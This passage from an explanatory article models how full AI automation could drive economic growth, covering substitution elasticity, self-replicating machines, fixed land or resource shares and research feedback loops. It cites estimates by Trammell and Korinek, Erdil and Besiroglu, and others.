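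An indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing an earlier trend, because the researchers compare recent data with a forecast in which each indicator's trend stops in 2010. They say both top-rated indicators are continuing their historical rise. Trammell also works on the tracker, so it is not fully independent of the 2025 statement.

The Stanford researchers dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. It might rise at first if machines multiply before output responds, but in an economy driven by capital accumulation, each unit of capital would eventually produce more and the ratio would fall. The researchers also dropped direct estimates of σ, which are hard to keep up to date. Most existing estimates are below one, and together with the tests they suggest that today's economy does not meet the condition.

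Past data cannot show that σ will stay low, because rising wages may eventually make even very expensive machines worth building. If a machine that could do all work cost five times as much as a worker and never got cheaper, wages growing 2% a year would catch up with its cost in about 80 years.

### Machines that make machines

The models so far use the same mix of capital and labour to make machines as to make consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, while consumer goods still need labour. Let s now be the share of capital that works at making capital, and let A be the amount of new capital that one unit of it makes in a year. Then

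growth of capital = sA − δ.

No labour appears in this formula, so capital can grow at a constant rate forever without any improvement in technology. If s is 25%, A is 0.5 and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows by 7.5% a year. Doubling A to 1 raises the growth rate to 20%, and doubling it again raises it to 45%.

How much people gain from the extra capital depends on capital's share of the cost of consumer goods. As capital grows relative to labour, that share falls towards zero if σ in consumer goods is below one, stays constant if σ is one (the Cobb-Douglas case), and rises towards one if σ is above one.

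Suppose capital starts with a third of the cost of consumer goods and labour does not change. Consumption then rises by these multiples:

| Rise in capital | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.19 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100-fold | 1.19 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 10,000-fold | 1.19 | 22 | 1,156 |

In the Cobb-Douglas column, consumption always grows a third as fast as capital. If A stays fixed, consumption grows at a constant rate, which is 2.5% a year in the example where A is 0.5. If A rises steadily, consumption growth rises without limit, and workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods throughout. Capital-augmenting progress in making machines is therefore necessary and sufficient for consumption to accelerate without further automation.

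At σ = 0.3, people would end up with only 19% more to consume even if machines multiplied faster every year. The two original requirements therefore apply again: firms would have to automate the tasks in consumer goods ever faster, and A would have to keep rising.

It is also unclear why anyone would keep building machines that add almost nothing to consumption. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) asks who would buy all the output. Another replies that an arms race, or a project to remake the world along religious or ideological lines, could absorb any amount of it. Both are possible, but such growth would do little for ordinary living standards.

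*The AI Industrial Explosion* also estimates how fast machines could reproduce themselves using current production methods. The calculation uses US data on what 398 sectors buy from one another, what equipment they use and how fast it wears out. It assumes that computers and $30,000 robots replace all workers, and that factories run around the clock. If the economy reinvested all its output, it would double in about 11 months. The doubling time rises to 1.2 years after allowing for costlier mining and energy and for construction delays, and to 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output.

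This growth rate is very high, but it is constant because the calculation holds technology fixed. The economy would approach it only after machinery rose from 1% of output to 17%, which the author expects to take several years. Some commenters think chip production would make the transition take longer. In a later part of the series, the author notes that production without people would need fewer offices, driver's cabs and personnel systems. That would raise A, but only once.

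If machines were close to reproducing themselves, nearly all the money spent on them would end up with owners of capital. The Stanford tracker tests for this by adding up how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital across its whole supply chain. In a fully self-reproducing loop, that share would be 100%. The share for electronics has been flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek likewise found little sign of such a loop in the supply chains for robots and computers.

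The Cobb-Douglas assumption for consumer goods has little direct support either. Trammell and Korinek think the case loosely resembles recent decades, in which manufacturing has come to use more capital while consumer services have kept employing many people. But they call it a technical possibility that depends heavily on σ being exactly one, and set it aside.

### A small but fixed share for land

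Now suppose machines can do every task, but production also needs land or another natural resource in fixed supply. If the resource always receives 5% of income, output is

Y = T·K^0.95·W^0.05,

where T is general technology and W is the amount of land. On a steady path capital grows as fast as output, so if T grows at rate g,

growth of output = g + 0.95 × growth of output = g/(1 − 0.95) = 20g.

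Technology that improves by 1% a year therefore supports growth of 20% a year, or 19% if it improves only machines. With capital's share at a third, as in the economy before full automation, the same formula gives 1.5%. Growth can become much faster despite scarce land, but the rate can't rise forever, because each doubling of capital lowers output per unit of capital by about 3.4%. Once growth is fast enough, this decline cancels the improvement in technology.

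The limit can take a very long time to matter. With T growing by 1% a year, 20% saving, 5% wear and half a unit of output per unit of capital at the start, growth would be:

| Years after full automation | With a 5% land share | Without land |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% a year | 6.0% a year |
| 50 | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 12.9% | 23% |
| 200 | 17.4% | 70% |
| Limit | 20% | None |

For the first few decades, it would be hard to tell the two economies apart.

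Even steady growth still requires improving technology here. Without it, capital would eventually stop growing, although in this example only after increasing about a million-fold. But steady progress is no longer enough for super-exponential growth, and this remains true under incomplete automation. If Z grows by 1% a year, the capital ceiling cannot sustain growth above 19%, however fast automation speeds up. Growth can keep rising only if the improvement in machines accelerates.

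### How research can overcome the limit

Research that expands with output can produce this acceleration. When T rises by 1%, output eventually rises by 20%. If research also rises by 20%, and technology grows a third as fast as research (r of one third), T rises by another 6.7%. Each round of increases is larger than the last, so growth becomes hyperbolic. Davidson and colleagues call this the economic feedback loop.

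The loop is strong enough whenever the fixed resource's share of income is below r. Erdil and Besiroglu express this as a threshold for the inputs that investment can increase, which must account for at least 68% of production if r is 0.32. Under full automation with a 5% land share, they would account for 95%. Capital's share today is far lower, so labour rather than land keeps the economy below the threshold.

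Partial automation of research would be enough. If research combines capital and labour in Cobb-Douglas form, the land share is 5% and r is one third, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that capital needs to account for only about 15% of research.

### If the resource is hard to replace

A constant 5% share assumes that σ between the resource and everything else is one. If σ is below one, the resource caps output, just as essential manual tasks do. In the long run, output can then grow only as fast as people find more of the resource or learn to produce more with each unit.

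How soon this matters depends heavily on σ. If the resource initially earns 5% of income and its effective supply never grows, unlimited machines could raise output at most 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, 20-fold at σ = 0.5 and 8,000-fold at σ = 0.75.

Research might help the economy use the resource more efficiently, but the feedback is now weaker. A 1% gain in that efficiency raises output by only 1%, so research rises by 1% and technology by a third of that. Growth eventually slows, even with production and research fully automated. Trammell and Korinek nevertheless expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because the feedback stays strong until the resource's share of income rises from 5% to about r. Reaching that share would take about a 9.5-fold rise in machines relative to the effective supply of the resource at σ = 0.5, but only a 2.6-fold rise at σ = 0.3, so the acceleration could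 be short if σ is that low.

Physical supplies of energy and land would allow much more growth. Trammell and Korinek put human energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, while Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply about one thousandth. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow nearly 70-fold before using all the habitable land, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think such limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether.

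Some resources could run short much sooner. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to between 17 and 18 months.

Technology can also reduce the need for a resource. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s. An older example is Britain's Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from substitution* cites Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's finding that population, wages and capital grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. Rents should have soared if the economy had still depended on land as much as before. The post attributes the flat rents to coal and steam power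 replacing much of what land had supplied.

Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in that share. This fits the Cobb-Douglas assumption, but the share could also stay flat if resources are hard to replace and technology has been raising their productivity just fast enough to keep up with the rest of the economy. Estimates for energy give some support to both views, since σ is often well below one over short periods but considerably higher when firms have longer to adjust. A sudden surge in growth would leave firms less time to adjust.
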